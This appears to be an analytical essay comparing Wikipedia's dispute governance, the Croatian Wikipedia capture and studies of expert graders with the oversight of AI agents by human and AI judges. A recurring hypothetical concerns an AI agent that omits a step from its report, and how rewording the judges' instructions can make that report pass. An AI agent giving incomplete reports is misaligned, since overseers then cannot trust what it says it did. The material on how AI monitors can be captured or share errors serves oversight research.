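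Mistakes can also stay in articles after the people who made them have gone. In October 2026 the ADL, whose own dispute with Wikipedia began over its rating as a source, complained in *Damage Done* that nobody had reviewed the work of banned editors. It found that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still intact, according to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS*. The ADL campaigns on this subject, and the figure means little unless we know what share of an ordinary editor's changes survives. A ban for bad conduct doesn't show that the edits were wrong, but if they were, a ruling on conduct would not correct them.

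Refusing to rule on content has not kept the committee out of politics. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), published in November, the pro-Palestinian advocacy group Tech for Palestine accuses the ADL and other organizations of intimidating editors and putting outside pressure on the committee. The rulings in the first four Palestine–Israel cases may have prevented something worse, but they did not end the dispute, and a fifth case followed.

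### What AI oversight would lose

Suppose the five overseers who split three to two over the agent's omitted step took their dispute to a top level that worked like the Arbitration Committee. It could find that one of them had never opened the log, or had lobbied colleagues in private, and remove that person from the panel. It could not say whether the agent's report was dishonest. (Honesty is a matter of the agent's conduct, but here it is the content of the overseers' dispute.)

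Wikipedia can leave such a question open because an article can be changed again tomorrow, but a developer has to decide whether to let the agent work on the next customer's records, and lost records may not be recoverable. If no senior body will answer, the decision is made by default or by whoever is in charge of the launch. No one would have the authority to define "dishonest" either, so the next five overseers could disagree about the same word.

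Conduct is also a weaker sign of bad judgment in an AI judge than in a person. A Wikipedia editor who insults people and ignores sources probably also writes bad articles, so removing editors for their behavior removes some of the errors. An AI judge can be courteous, keep to the word limit, cite the log accurately and still repeatedly reach the wrong verdict on the same kind of case. A top level of appeal that reviewed only conduct would miss these errors.

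A body that rules on conduct would still be useful, because a judge that invents evidence should be removed even if its verdict is right. But the developer would also need a second body with the power to decide the disputed question and interpret the rule. Keeping the two separate would preserve some of Wikipedia's protection against a group taking over one of them. Whenever the first body removes a judge, someone should recheck a sample of that judge's past verdicts, a step the ADL says Wikipedia leaves out.

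A developer can also test for favoritism directly, which is hard to do on Wikipedia, where everyone can see usernames. It could give the same disputes to two panels and tell only one of them which team built each agent. If that panel is more lenient toward agents from well-regarded teams, the developer should remove team names from the disputes panels review.

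## Croatian Wikipedia: when a small group takes over the procedure

The Arbitration Committee has authority only over the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and the editors of each write their own policies and choose their own administrators. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation into its articles and blocked editors who objected.

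The edition still had administrators, votes and rules throughout those years. This is procedural capture, in which a group controls a decision procedure and uses it for its own ends while leaving its formal steps in place. The main study of the case is *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024). An earlier version (Kharazian and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from research on governments between corruption, which means getting the existing rules applied in your favor, and capture, which means shaping the basic rules. An administrator who spares a friend from a block is corrupt in this sense. Also picking the people who investigate administrators would be closer to capture.

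### How the group gained control

The founding editors of the Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. According to a founder of the Serbian Wikipedia whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed, one of them was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can grant or remove administrator status. Editors could then become administrators only through personal relationships with a core group. The group also used sock puppet accounts to rig votes on new administrators.

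Another member of the group set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the Croatian administrators settled important decisions before presenting a united position on the site. To anyone reading the public page, several administrators would have appeared to reach the same view independently. Editors sometimes have good reasons to talk in private, for instance when they are collecting evidence for an arbitration case.

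Checkusers, who can see accounts' IP addresses, should have caught the sock puppets. A steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all editions, told Kharazian and colleagues that this second administrator had installed two checkusers along with several friendly administrators. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to clear him during an investigation.

Holding one of these positions helped the group keep the others. Sock puppets could help elect a friendly administrator, and a friendly checkuser could overlook the sock puppets at the next election. An honest newcomer who wanted a position with the power to expose this would first have had to win a rigged vote.

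Editors who complained risked a block. The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block someone, but administrators still cited rules when it suited them. One blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects because of small faults in language or style. One editor compared the administrators to medieval lords who feared only intervention by another administrator, which was unlikely once their friends held most of the positions.

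The group's motives were partly personal. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes a report for the Wikimedia Foundation that describes the group's members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". An outsider looking for a disciplined political organization might therefore have missed them.

### The article on Jasenovac

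Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945. The regime massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political dissidents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp".

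The article also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower estimates of people known for denying the camp's crimes. Wikipedia's policies do not require equal weight for unequal evidence, although reporting both sides and citing sources for each made the article look neutral. An editor could have pointed this out in an open discussion, but on the Croatian edition the same people who would decide the question might have blocked anyone who did.

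Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, wrote that historical revisionism had by then become part of mainstream rhetoric in Croatia. Some editors may have sincerely believed the article's claims. When a procedure works, editors who are sincere but wrong meet others who can safely disagree with them, but by 2017 many of those others had left.

### Why correction took so long

According to Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia*, editors began complaining in about 2007 and the press took up the story in 2010. In 2013, editors opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, a site where people from all the Wikimedia projects discuss shared problems. Volunteers banned the group's leader from every project only in November 2020, after another request for comment and about 13 years after the first complaints.

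Within Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators handled complaints about themselves. They responded with what the Foundation's report calls well-known disinformation tactics, such as changing the subject to other people's faults and discrediting and bullying their critics. Many of the editors best able to document the abuse gave up and stopped editing.

Anybody could discuss the problem on Meta-Wiki, outside the Croatian edition, but these discussions did not bring the administrators under control. The stewards and the Foundation's staff had the technical power to intervene, but Wikipedia's tradition of local self-government made them reluctant to use it. Language was probably an obstacle too, because outsiders needed to read Croatian and know some of the history to judge the article on Jasenovac.

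The Foundation began planning its report while volunteers were debating the ban. It hired an outside expert, a native speaker who remained anonymous. The report, published in June 2021, explained how the group had taken control, but volunteers had already ended that control by then. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones credits the volunteers, and Kharazian and colleagues attribute the removal of the administrators largely to volunteers.

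The expert blamed the split of a shared Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia into national editions, which let editors sort themselves by political views. He recommended that the Croatian editors rebuild their local governance with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the other editions, and consider merging their edition back into the Serbo-Croatian one. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of separate editions.

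Joint appointments would have made it much harder for one local group to pick its own overseers. But a group that gained control of the joint process could appoint administrators on every edition at once.

Removing the group did not fix the edition's problems either. One of the new administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules. In October 2022, almost two years after the ban, the policy on blocking was still a proposal.

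### Why the Serbian edition seemed to resist

The split into separate national editions cannot fully explain the capture, because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedias. To find out what else mattered, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian one, five across many editions, and one on the English Wikipedia. They identified three factors that together made capture more likely: the edition's value as a target, closed appointments, and a lack of formal rules binding administrators.

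| Edition | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month | Value as a target | Appointments | Rules binding administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | High | Closed | Weak |
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | High | Open | Extensive |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | Lower | Not examined in detail | Not examined in detail |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | Lower | Not examined in detail | Not examined in detail |

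An edition is a valuable target if it has many readers who might respond to a nationalist story. The Serbo-Croatian edition is a less valuable target than the Croatian one, even though it has more than twice as many articles, because search engines favor the Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions and hardly anyone calls their own language Serbo-Croatian. One interviewee described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts" from the other three.

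The Serbian edition was as attractive a target for takeover as the Croatian one but appointed people far more freely. One of its founders recalled making anybody who edited for a month an administrator, and anybody who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This spread power among people who disagreed, although it could also have let a patient infiltrator qualify. Another editor remembered liberals and right-wingers as split about "50-50", so neither side could easily shield its own members. Kharazian and colleagues also cite research by Shi and colleagues, which found that politically mixed groups wrote better articles on political subjects, apparently because they argued for longer.

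The Serbian edition also had rules for removing an administrator who abused the position or lost the community's confidence. In June 2021, the Croatian page on administrators described the role and listed everyone who had held it, but did not explain how to remove an administrator. Voters in the Serbian elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made sock puppets harder to prepare. Serbia also had a local Wikimedia chapter, a nonprofit whose public work attracted outside attention.

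### What four editions can show

The comparison is good evidence that a shared language, the same software and a similar history of conflict do not by themselves lead to capture. The interviews also show step by step how the Croatian group gained control, a process that a statistical study of hundreds of editions might miss.

Four editions are too few to show how much each factor matters, because three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways. The two editions that the researchers studied in depth differ in both openness and rules, and also in number of speakers and whether they have a local chapter. Kharazian and colleagues expect moderate risk for a valuable edition with open appointments but weak rules, or the reverse. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested on either of these two editions.

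Some of the missing rules may also be a result of the capture. By June 2021 the group had run the edition for about a decade, and it had no reason to write a rule for removing its own members. Interviewees' memories of the years before 2011 are better evidence of what caused the capture. But they gave these accounts after the outcome was known, and much of the account of Croatian appointments comes from a founder of the rival edition. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, so they held the interviews in English, and two former administrators said to have played key roles did not reply.

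Later events have made the Serbian edition a less clear example of resistance. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the edition's users from all Wikimedia projects on March 30, 2026. The six were administrators and highly active editors. Two Serbian magazines had earlier alleged nationalist or pro-government bias in the edition's articles, and much of the press interpreted the bans as action against an ultranationalist group. But an experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

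The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Perhaps a group took control of the edition after the 2022 interviews, in which case early openness protected it only for some years. The articles may have been biased without any group controlling the procedure, or the bans may have had nothing to do with articles. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that three more administrators voluntarily gave up their positions after the bans.

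The bans also show a risk of outside intervention. An authority that can remove a group that has taken over a wiki can also remove an innocent group, and observers can't tell which has happened unless the reasons are published. In the Croatian case, there was a public debate before the leader's ban and a long report afterwards. One editor who commented on the Serbian bans advised patience, noting that the Croatian report took more than half a year to appear. That advice is fair as long as an explanation eventually comes.

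### Milder forms on larger editions

On a large edition, a group can gain influence without controlling appointments. In 2009, the English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee sanctioned several editors who had used a secret mailing list to coordinate in disputes about Eastern Europe. Unlike the Croatian group, these editors had not chosen the people who judged them. Still, their coordination was detected only because someone leaked the list's archive. An editor closing one of those disputes would have had trouble telling five independent opinions from five coordinated ones.

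Large communities are not necessarily safe from capture. In 2021, the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users of the Chinese Wikipedia over concerns about infiltration, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Later reports, which Kharazian and colleagues summarize, alleged that the banned users had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfered in elections for administrators and harassed other volunteers. There was also a fear that somebody could extort or persecute users who had access to personal information. Such threats can force honest officials to help a group take over, and no rule about appointments would prevent that. (Two closers later came to make a large share of the deletion decisions on the same edition, but that is a separate matter, and there is no evidence that it involved capture.)

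Experienced editors can also use the rules against people they disagree with. Suppose a newcomer adds a paragraph that an established editor dislikes. The established editor removes it for bad formatting, then for a weak source, and then reports the newcomer for restoring it too often. Each step may be correct under some rule, and the unfairness becomes visible only in comparison with other cases. If the established editor removes 30 of 40 badly formatted additions from one side of a dispute and 4 of 40 from the other, formatting is probably not the real reason. A count like this could have been used against the Croatian administrators who deleted LGBT material over questions of style, if anybody had been in a position to act on it.

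Some concentration of power seems normal. Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Shaw and Hill, which found that most large projects of this kind become oligarchic as they grow, because a small group of early leaders consolidates its power. If most large projects become oligarchic and open capture is rare, an oligarchy alone is weak evidence that anyone is abusing power.

One argument for giving experienced insiders more power is that they know the sources, recognize manipulators who return under new names, and have seen most bad arguments before. The steward who described the Croatian takeover thought secret groups pose little risk on mature editions such as the English one, because the existing power structures there are hard to subvert. The departure of dissenters can also be good for an encyclopedia, as when people who want to fill it with conspiracy theories leave because others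 keep asking them for sources.

This defense is at least partly right about rules. The Serbian voting requirement protected the edition because it favored insiders, making newcomers wait three months. The Croatian edition suffered from having too few rules that restrained the powerful. But experience alone did not protect it, since the group that did the damage consisted of experienced insiders. The English edition also had a committee that the members of the mailing list did not control.

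### Signs an outsider could watch

Even someone who could not read Croatian could have noticed a lot about the takeover from public records. The table lists seven signs and what the equivalent of each would be if one developer chose and instructed all the AI judges.

| Warning sign | What to check on Wikipedia | Counterpart with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Few people control appointments | The number of active bureaucrats and of recent new administrators | Present from the start, so it cannot serve as a warning |
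| Investigators depend on the people they investigate | Who put the checkusers in place | Whether the team that builds an agent also picks its judges or their auditors |
| Decisions arrive ready-made | Discussions where administrators agree at once | Weak, because judges with the same instructions will often agree anyway |
| Critics face sanctions | Blocks soon after criticism of an administrator | Whether the developer replaces or retrains judges soon after unwelcome verdicts |
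| Enforcement is one-sided | How often each side's edits fall foul of the same rule | How often each team's agents do |
| Critics leave | Departures of editors who had disagreed with administrators | None, because AI judges do not resign |
| Results diverge from those of outsiders | The same article in other languages | The same disputes put to judges that another organization chose |

None of these signs proves capture. Small editions often have one bureaucrat and no procedure for removing administrators because the few people who run them know each other and haven't needed one. Suppose that 3 of 300 editions were captured, and that all 3 had a single active bureaucrat, but so did a third of the others. Flagging every edition with this sign would flag 102, of which 99 were not captured. Divergence from other editions is also ambiguous. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of articles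 on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre in which several editions each gave a distinct account. The signs are most useful in combination, for deciding where to send a reader who knows the language and the subject.

Two of the clearest signs of capture in the Croatian case were the appointments and the departures of critics, and an outsider would have neither sign if the judges were AIs. Capture could also be much faster, because a developer can change every judge's behavior by editing one line of their instructions, whereas the Croatian group needed years to fill positions with its friends.

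Imagine that five AI judges replace the mixed panel that split three to two over the agent's omitted step. A manager with a launch deadline adds a sentence to the judges' instructions that defines a dishonest report as one containing a false statement. The agent's report contains no false statements, so all five judges now approve it. Nobody has bribed, threatened or removed anybody, and the manager may believe the definition is an improvement. Measured disagreement falls to 0, which looks like progress on a dashboard.

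AI judges allow a check that Wikipedia never had, because they can decide old cases again without remembering their earlier verdicts. The developer could keep 200 past disputes and have the judges decide them before and after every change to the instructions. If the judges call 60 reports dishonest under the old instructions and 25 under the new ones, the difference can't be due to the cases, which are the same. Some verdicts would vary by chance, and running the old instructions twice would show how many. Somebody would then have to defend the remaining changes in verdicts publicly, or at least to colleagues outside the team.

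The example of the Croatian checkusers suggests that someone the manager did not appoint and cannot dismiss should run this test. That person should hold the 200 disputes, along with a dated record of every change to the instructions and every judge the developer has replaced. If the manager who rewrites the instructions also selected the disputes, they could easily leave out every report with an omitted step.

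## Expert graders: voting compared with discussion

Rerunning 200 old disputes shows whether new instructions changed the verdicts, but not which verdicts were right. Wikipedia's record is little help with this, because its disputes rarely have a correct answer to check against. Some grading and labeling tasks do have one, or something close to it, so researchers can use them to test whether discussion makes graders more accurate or only makes them agree more.

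Graders who disagree about a case usually settle it in one of three ways. They can take a majority vote, have a senior grader break the tie when two graders working separately disagree, or discuss the case until they all agree or declare it unresolved.

### Twenty-five eye scans that a majority missed

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every image they had graded differently until all three accepted one grade.

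The specialists' consensus rated 210 of the 1,813 gradable images as moderate or worse. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of the three caught 88%, and they caught the other 25 (11.9%) only through discussion. On 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no disease. The specialists discussed only images they had disagreed on, so at least one of them must have given each of these a different grade. A vote corrects one grader's mistake, but when two of the three overlook the same tiny lesion, the third needs a chance to point it out.

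Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist looked for the cause wherever their majority grade differed from the consensus. Of 193 such differences, 69 came from missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 from artifacts such as dust on the lens. Another 30 were disagreements over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. In their own discussions, the retina specialists found the official definitions too vague for some images on the border between two grades, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on narrower ones.

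The study's weakness is that its reference standard was the consensus of the same three specialists. An "error" by their majority vote therefore means a case where they later changed their minds. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, raising 97 and lowering 16. These figures fit two explanations: discussion corrected missed disease, or it made the specialists too quick to see disease. Following the patients to see whose eyes got worse could show which is right.

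The choice of standard also affected how Krause and colleagues judged the AI system they were building to grade the scans. Sharper images raised the system's score for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect, when the team measured it against the consensus, but barely improved the score when they used the majority vote. A developer who relies on a vote could therefore miss a real improvement. Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, but the team used consensus grades for only 3,737 of the images they developed the system on, compared with nearly 1.7 million that nobody discussed.

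### Tie-breakers and second panels

Using a senior tie-breaker takes less time than a discussion because nobody has to meet. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* describes an Indian screening program in which a senior retinal specialist settles disagreements between an optometrist and an ophthalmologist. The resulting grades serve as the reference standard, so any mistake the specialist makes counts as the correct answer.

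Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared a tie-breaker, a majority vote and a single reader on photographs of 129 eyes, and repeated each method to see whether it gave the same grades again. All three were reproducible, and the majority vote was the most reproducible. But the vote left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two, so Domalpally and colleagues recommended the tie-breaker. If the ungraded eyes were the hardest ones, leaving them out would have made the vote look more consistent than it was. Reproducibility also doesn't show that the grades were correct, because a method can repeat the same mistakes.

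A second panel that never talks to the first is a better check. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compares two separate panels of three radiologists who read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Each radiologist first read the images alone, then discussed disagreements with the rest of their panel anonymously in writing. Two rounds of comments settled 88% of the disagreements. The table shows how closely the two panels agreed under four rules, on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

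| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any one reader is enough | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

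Which rule works best depends on why the readers disagree. Fractures are hard to spot but easy to accept once someone points them out, so recording a fracture whenever any reader reported one worked as well as discussion and took no extra time. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, where readers have to judge how much is enough to report. On one X-ray, a radiologist who was outvoted on whether the heart was enlarged convinced the other two by measuring its width against the chest. One careful overseer is enough to catch an agent's missing log entry, as with a fracture, but judging whether the omission was serious enough to report is more like judging the fluid, where discussion helped most.

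The two panels agreed less on nodules after discussion, because one panel began answering "hedge" instead of "absent". On one image of a possible collapsed lung, the panels settled on opposite answers, so discussion would have seemed successful to anyone who looked at only one panel. After discussion, one panel also reported more of every finding except fractures, so a panel's agreement may partly reflect its own habits.

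### Letting a discussion fail

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One task was to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic. The other was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. This second task had official guidelines, and 25 of its sentences had a known answer. Workers first answered alone. The system then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and they argued in a text chat under invented names. Afterwards, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

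Schaekermann and colleagues don't report the overall share of cases resolved, but their test on 136 two-against-one groups implies that either 46% or 54% ended with everyone accepting the original majority's answer. The remaining groups either failed to agree or adopted the dissenter's answer. They take the roughly even split as evidence that the procedure discouraged groupthink. This evidence is weak because nearly all the remaining groups may have failed to agree, in which case dissenters rarely persuaded the majority.

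Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the case being subjective. However, members gave these reasons after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. The initial split is a better predictor because it is known before the discussion. Some groups lost a member and continued as one against one. The odds of resolving a case were about half as high for two-against-one groups as for these pairs (e^−0.67 ≈ 0.51). If a pair had a 60% chance, a similar group of three would have had about a 43% chance.

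Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were also less likely to resolve a case and, when they did, less likely to be right. Perhaps a member with decisive evidence writes more than the others, so similar amounts suggest that nobody has any.

On the sentences with known answers, workers were significantly more accurate after discussion than before. They also did better than workers who only reconsidered their answers, even when those workers had seen that others disagreed. This suggests that the arguments helped, not just the chance to reconsider. But the two comparison conditions had only 24 and 26 workers. The analysis also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so some of the gain may have come from workers giving up on sentences they would have got wrong.

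### Arguing in writing

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) adapted Wikipedia's talk pages and dispute resolution for workers who are never online together. A worker answers a question and may have to write a reason. If an earlier worker argued for the opposite answer, the new worker reads that argument and can switch answers.

On 20 difficult sentences about where people had lived, this method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote that cost the same. Hiring more voters didn't help, because most people got the same sentences wrong. Having to write a reason seemed to help by itself. Before they could switch answers, workers who had to justify theirs were right 66% of the time, against 59% for workers who only answered.

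The 84% also depended on weighting the votes and keeping only workers who wrote fairly complex explanations. More seriously, the correct answer to all 20 questions was "true", so anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have raised their scores. The experiment therefore can't show how often arguments persuade people to believe false claims.

*Cicero* (2018) brought back live, multi-turn argument and raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% on a word-association game. Overseers should not expect a gain nearly this large on contested judgments, which seldom have an answer that becomes obvious once someone explains it.

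### When a confident grader sways the rest

Discussion improves accuracy only if good arguments persuade people more than bad ones do. In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from correct answers as good arguments moved toward them. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some arguments themselves. Workers who read these switched answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for those who read other workers' arguments, but their switches were no more likely to be correct. Their final accuracy was higher, at 80% compared with 71%, but the difference could be due to chance.

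Deferring to the best grader can make a panel less accurate. If three graders judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If a senior colleague who is right 85% of the time replaces one of them, and the other two copy that colleague, the panel is always unanimous but right only 85% of the time.

*DeliChess* (2026) shows how much agreement can rise when people see an authoritative answer. Twelve candidates for annotation work labeled remarks from group discussions of chess puzzles. Their agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3% after they saw those labels. The paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement, because it measures how people respond to seeing the answer.

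Private first judgments are the simplest protection, and they leave a record of who changed their mind and in which direction. Krause, Schaekermann and Duggan all used them. Schaekermann's workers also gave their final answers privately, so nobody had to concede in front of the group. Anonymity should keep graders from deferring to a famous name, but neither Schaekermann nor Duggan compared anonymous graders with named ones, so how much it helps is unknown. In a small company, colleagues may recognize each other's writing even without names.

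Written discussion seems to work almost as well as meeting in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, with and without a rubric that listed particular features of the eye. Schaekermann's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, reports that structuring the arguments about medical images made discussion more efficient without making it less reliable.

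### How people settle disputes about AI outputs

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) settled disputed labels on whether AI outputs contained hallucinations (unsupported claims) by having two people judge each case without seeing each other's decision, then discuss their answers. However, both had already read two AI models' explanations, so the same confident text could have swayed them both. They were also coauthors of the paper, as were the professor and assistant professor who approved the results, so they would hardly count as uninvolved on Wikipedia.

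Another approach replaces the other graders with an AI model that only asks questions. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, built a model that presses annotators to explain and defend their labels. Their participants reached 64.8% accuracy on the task about people and places, compared with 48.9% in Schaekermann's data. There was no difference on sarcasm. The two groups worked years apart, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap, and 48.9% is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Still, the method doesn't require gathering people at the same time, which Khadar and colleagues estimate takes up to four hours for ten items. It also removes the influence of a confident colleague, although a model can steer people through its choice of questions.

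Simulating the whole discussion with AI models works less well. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), simulated debates that started from two human experts' independent labels recovered only about half of the judgments the experts reached together.

### When to record the split

Some disagreements remain after careful training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session on how to use the rating scales, then asked them to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about those about ADHD.

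The psychiatrists disagreed most about how well a response made clear the limits of an AI. One gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of 170 responses that the second psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5, the first rated 163 at 2. The average is 3, and a model trained on it would learn a rule that no psychiatrist on the panel holds.

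Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible, which goes further than their evidence. The rating guide could have stated whether a reminder was required, which would probably have brought the scores closer together. The psychiatrists discussed practice cases beforehand but did not discuss their disputed ratings afterward, so nobody knows how many disagreements would have remained if they had.

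Recording every first answer would also be a mistake, because some disagreements come from simple errors, such as an ophthalmologist overlooking a microaneurysm. Graders should therefore look again and discuss the case before anyone records a split. If they disagree because a rule is unclear, they can try to fix the rule, as in *Judgment Sieve* (2023), where groups end a discussion by writing a guideline for similar cases instead of a label for one. Any disagreement that remains after that is worth recording.

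The record should separate people who hold opposite views from people who think nobody can tell. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure of ambiguity that allows for this by including a "can't solve" answer. If three of the five overseers of the database move voted "dishonest" and two voted "can't tell", they would need more evidence, but if the other two voted "honest", they might need a clearer rule. However, graders can use the extra option to avoid hard cases, as the panel that hedged on nodules may have done.

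Recording how graders split also helps a developer test an AI judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the AI conversation turns they labeled. On a two-way scale, an AI judge matched the most common human label 75.5% of the time when two of the five had chosen it, and 80% of the time when three or four had. The gap is small, but a judge that contradicts all five people probably has a different problem from one that sides with two against three, and a developer with only one label per case couldn't tell the two apart.

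A developer that has to act before its overseers agree can still record the vote as three to two and note that they disagreed about the meaning of "dishonest". If it later defines the word, it can find the cases that depended on the definition and change only those. The arguments are also worth storing, because in an experiment in Schaekermann's thesis, ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately when they could read specialists' written discussions of those cases.

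## Panels of AI judges: shared errors and when to ask a human

The simplest way to use several AI judges on one output is to let them vote. Each model receives the same material, such as an agent's report, its log and the rule against dishonest reports, and returns a verdict without seeing the other verdicts. A program then takes the majority, or the average if the judges give scores. It can also give more weight to judges that did well on earlier cases with known answers. A panel costs little and answers quickly, so a developer can use one on every report an agent writes.

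The hope is that the judges' mistakes cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that five judges are each right 80% of the time, and that one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right add up to

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

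The panel is therefore right 94.2% of the time and makes less than a third as many mistakes as a single judge. Nine such judges would be right 98% of the time. But these figures hold only if the judges make mistakes independently, and AI judges tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Five judges, fewer than two votes

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much a panel loses. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of *n* judges has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

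*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With five judges and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a guide to how often a majority is right. Two panels can have the same individual accuracy and the same correlation but perform very differently. For example, five judges might all copy one verdict on a random half of the cases and judge independently on the rest. If each is right 80% of the time, *r* is 0.5 and the majority is right 87% of the time. In another panel, all five judges might be right on two-thirds of the cases, but each have only a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, on the remaining third. Individual accuracy is again 80% and *r* is again 0.5, but the majority is right only 77% of the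 time, which is worse than using one judge.

The second panel does badly because voting amplifies whatever most of the judges tend to do. If most of them are likely to miss a certain kind of omission, the panel is even more likely to miss it.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the three wrong answers at random would have given 33%. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

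Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on them more often than chance. Still, shared mistakes make a panel less reliable, whether they come from shared training or a misleading question.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are after correcting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, they are halfway between that baseline and a perfect match, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made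 more similar mistakes, even when the models compared came from different developers.

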